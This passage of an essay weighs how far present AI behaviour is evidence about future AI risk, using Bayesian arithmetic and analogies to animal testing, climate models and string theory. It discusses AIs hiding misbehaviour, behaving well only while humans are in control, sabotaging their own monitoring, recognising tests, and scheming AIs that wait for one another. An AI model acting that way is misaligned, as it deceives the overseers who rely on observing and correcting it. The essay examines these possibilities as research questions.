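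The same discount applies to bad behaviour. Without the discount, bad behaviour has a probability of 0.1 if future AI will be safe and 0.7 if it will be catastrophic. That is a ratio of 7 in favour of catastrophe, so one bad result raises the probability of catastrophe from 20 percent to about 64 percent. With the discount, the probabilities are 0.34 and 0.46, the ratio is about 1.4, and the same result raises the probability of catastrophe only to about 25 percent. A pessimist who says chatbots are too unlike superintelligence for their good behaviour to matter must say much the same about their bad behaviour.

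With ratios this close to 1, people's beliefs will stay near where they started. Someone who begins at 50 percent and sees good behaviour ends at 45 percent, while someone who begins at 1 percent ends at about 0.8 percent. The researcher Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum) thinks this explains much of the disagreement about AI risk. Some people ask how the world would look different if AI weren't going to kill everyone, as though they needed evidence to lower a high probability, whereas he starts with a low probability and wants evidence to raise it. He adds that nobody has a clear way to choose the starting point.

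Pessimists can argue that good behaviour is weaker evidence than bad, because a capable AI might behave well on purpose. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. The first is that an AI might be good at hiding misbehaviour, like a cyclist who passes his drug tests because he conceals his doping in an unusually sophisticated way. The second, the King Lear problem, is that an AI might really be well behaved while humans are in control and change once they aren't. Lear had to decide how much power to give each daughter before he had seen how any of them behaved with power over him.

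The King Lear problem is a reason to discount evidence from current systems, but not to discount good behavior more than bad. If gaining power can change a well-behaved system, it can also change a badly behaved one, which may have cheated only because its developers gave it an impossible task.

A test that a dangerous AI can pass by hiding its aims can give much stronger evidence when the AI fails than when it passes. Suppose a safe AI passes 99 percent of the time, and a dangerous one that hides its aims passes 90 percent of the time because it occasionally slips. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 in favour of safety, while a failure has a ratio of 10 in favour of danger. If the initial probability of danger is 20 percent, it falls to about 18.5 percent after a pass and rises to about 71 percent after a failure. The small fall and the large rise balance out on average because failures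 would be rare.

But the argument works only for failures that a safe AI would hardly ever produce. Current models fail tests for many ordinary reasons. If a safe AI would fail 30 percent of the time and a dangerous one 35 percent, a failure has a likelihood ratio of less than 1.2. A model that covertly sabotages its own monitoring when no task gives it a reason to would be much stronger evidence than another model that rewrites a sloppy test.

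Barak doubts that hiding could work for long. The AI would have to hide successfully every time while still failing at other things, and there will be many copies of each model and several companies releasing models of similar ability. If each of 500 copies had an independent 1 percent chance of giving itself away, the chance that all of them stayed hidden would be less than 1 percent. Copies of one model aren't independent, though, because they tend to make the same decisions in the same situations.

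Ryan Greenblatt replied to Barak with a harder case, in which all AIs above some level of ability reliably hide their scheming and are willing to wait for one another. Researchers could then study only the weaker AIs they catch, which differ from the others in the way that matters because they don't hide reliably. Greenblatt didn't think this case was certain, and he expected researchers to be able to study scheming to some extent beforehand. Barak agreed that scheming is among the harder things to study, but thought current models could still yield useful insights, even if one is that the problem gets worse with scale.

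One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about scheming predicted in the discussion that the rate of observed misbehaviour would fall to zero, because models would get better at noticing tests and companies would train directly against whatever misbehaviour they could see. The co-author expected this to look like progress. Optimists also expect observed misbehaviour to fall, so a falling rate by itself would favour neither side. It would help to know whether the rate fell equally in tests that models couldn't recognise as tests.

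The discount therefore changes as AI improves. More capable models are more like the systems people worry about, so their behaviour is more informative about those systems. But they are also better at telling when someone is watching, which makes their good behaviour weaker evidence, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### Animals, climate and strings

Biologists face a version of this problem whenever they test a substance on animals. The philosopher Daniel Steel called one part of it the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. To know whether rats are a good stand-in for people, you need to know how the substance acts in people, but if you knew that, you wouldn't need the rats. *Models and mechanisms* adds the difficulty of justifying extrapolation even when the animal and the human differ in ways that affect the result.

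Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out step by step how an effect comes about in the animal, then compare animal and human only at the steps where they are most likely to differ. One of his cases is aflatoxin, a poison from mould on crops, which readily causes liver cancer in rats but rarely in mice. The liver turns aflatoxin into a compound that damages DNA. Mice neutralise this compound very efficiently, but rats and humans don't, so the rat is the better guide to humans. Researchers could reach this conclusion without fully knowing how the cancer develops in people.

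Trott writes in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that many problems in research on language models are questions about the limits of extrapolation. Wang and colleagues traced part of emergent misalignment to a feature inside GPT-4o. Steel's method suggests that researchers could check whether bad training data has the same effect on the corresponding feature in each larger model. This would be better evidence than similar behaviour alone, because two models can behave alike for different reasons.

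The comparison with toxicology fails because toxicologists can examine human tissue and count cancers among people who ate contaminated food, while nobody can examine a superintelligence that hasn't been built. A more capable AI may also have steps in its reasoning that the smaller one lacked, such as working out whether it is being tested, and researchers can't compare a step they don't know exists.

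Climate science is closer to the AI case because it also involves claims about conditions nobody has observed. Parker (2009) argues in *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* that a climate model's fit with past observations can confirm only the model's adequacy for a particular purpose, not the model itself. The same distinction is useful for alignment methods. GPT-4's behaviour is good evidence that human feedback is adequate for making a chatbot, but it is a separate hypothesis that the method can control a system able to overpower its developers.

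Climate scientists had to make this kind of judgement when some models in a recent generation, known as CMIP6, predicted much more warming than earlier research had. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* describes how they gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but kept using them for other variables. Doing this well requires a link between how well a model matches present observations and what it predicts for the future. Yale Climate Connections' *Why imperfect climate models are more helpful than you think* (2025) describes such a link. Models that showed more warming for recent decades also had a higher transient climate response, which is roughly the warming when steadily rising carbon dioxide has doubled. Since scientists know how much the world has warmed, they could use this pattern to cut nearly 1°C from the top of the models' range.

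Optimists have no such pattern for AI, which would relate some measurement of today's models to the danger of later ones. Climate scientists could draw theirs only because they had many models that each calculated both of the quantities it related. No theory on either side of the AI dispute calculates both how often a model cheats today and whether a superintelligence would kill people. Climate models also rest on physics that scientists have tested independently. Garfinkel similarly says that people who analyse climate risk have models of some validity and evidence about past changes in temperature, while those who analyse AI risk have fuzzy analogies and a single case of evolved intelligence.

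Even with these advantages, climate scientists limit what they claim. In *Can we trust climate models?*, Hargreaves and Annan think it credible that the world will warm by around 2 to 4°C over the 21st century, depending on emissions, and that land will warm about 50 percent more than the oceans. They find little evidence that predictions for small areas are trustworthy. By that standard, trusting a forecast that AI will become much more capable is no particular reason to trust a forecast of its goals.

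Physicists have argued most directly about whether a theory can earn credit without tests. String theory says that particles are tiny vibrating strings, but experiments can't reach the energies at which this would show. In his 2013 book *String Theory and the Scientific Method*, the philosopher Richard Dawid gave three reasons to trust it anyway. He argued that physicists had looked hard for alternatives and found none, that earlier theories from the same tradition had turned out well, and that string theory had explained things nobody designed it to explain. One of those earlier theories predicted the Higgs particle in 1964, and physicists found it in 2012.

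Dawid later worked out the first reason mathematically with Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger. The idea is that a failed search for rivals is evidence that few rivals exist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theory is equally likely to have few or many possible rivals. It has a 50 percent chance of being right if there are few and a 10 percent chance if there are many, so its initial probability is 30 percent. A search has an 80 percent chance of finding no rivals if there are few and a 40 percent chance if there are many. If the search finds none, the probability that there are few rises to about 67 percent, and the theory's probability rises to about 37 percent.

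The physicists George Ellis and Joe Silk objected in *Nature* in 2014 to the idea that a theory could be elegant and explanatory enough not to need experimental tests. The physicist Carlo Rovelli complained about the word "confirmation", which a philosopher may use for anything that makes a theory somewhat more probable, whereas scientists use it for theories they can rely on. Evidence that raises a theory's probability from 30 to 37 percent confirms it only in the philosopher's sense. Dawid doesn't say that his arguments can replace experiments, but Rovelli's complaint is fair, and it applies to anyone who says that events have confirmed their view of AI.

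Dawid's first argument doesn't directly help either side, because each side's hypothesis is a rival to the other's. Pessimists could adapt it to say that people have looked for a way to align superintelligence and found none, so perhaps few exist. The strength of that argument depends on how hard people have looked, and until recently few researchers were looking.

His second argument depends on the record of similar theories. The pessimists' record is mixed, as Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson shows. On the optimists' side, Barnett and colleagues point out that cars, planes and electricity all became much safer as people built them, observed the failures and made changes. This is a good reason to expect the same of most AI products, but a weaker one in the case Yudkowsky and Soares describe, because the failures of those earlier technologies left people alive to fix them.
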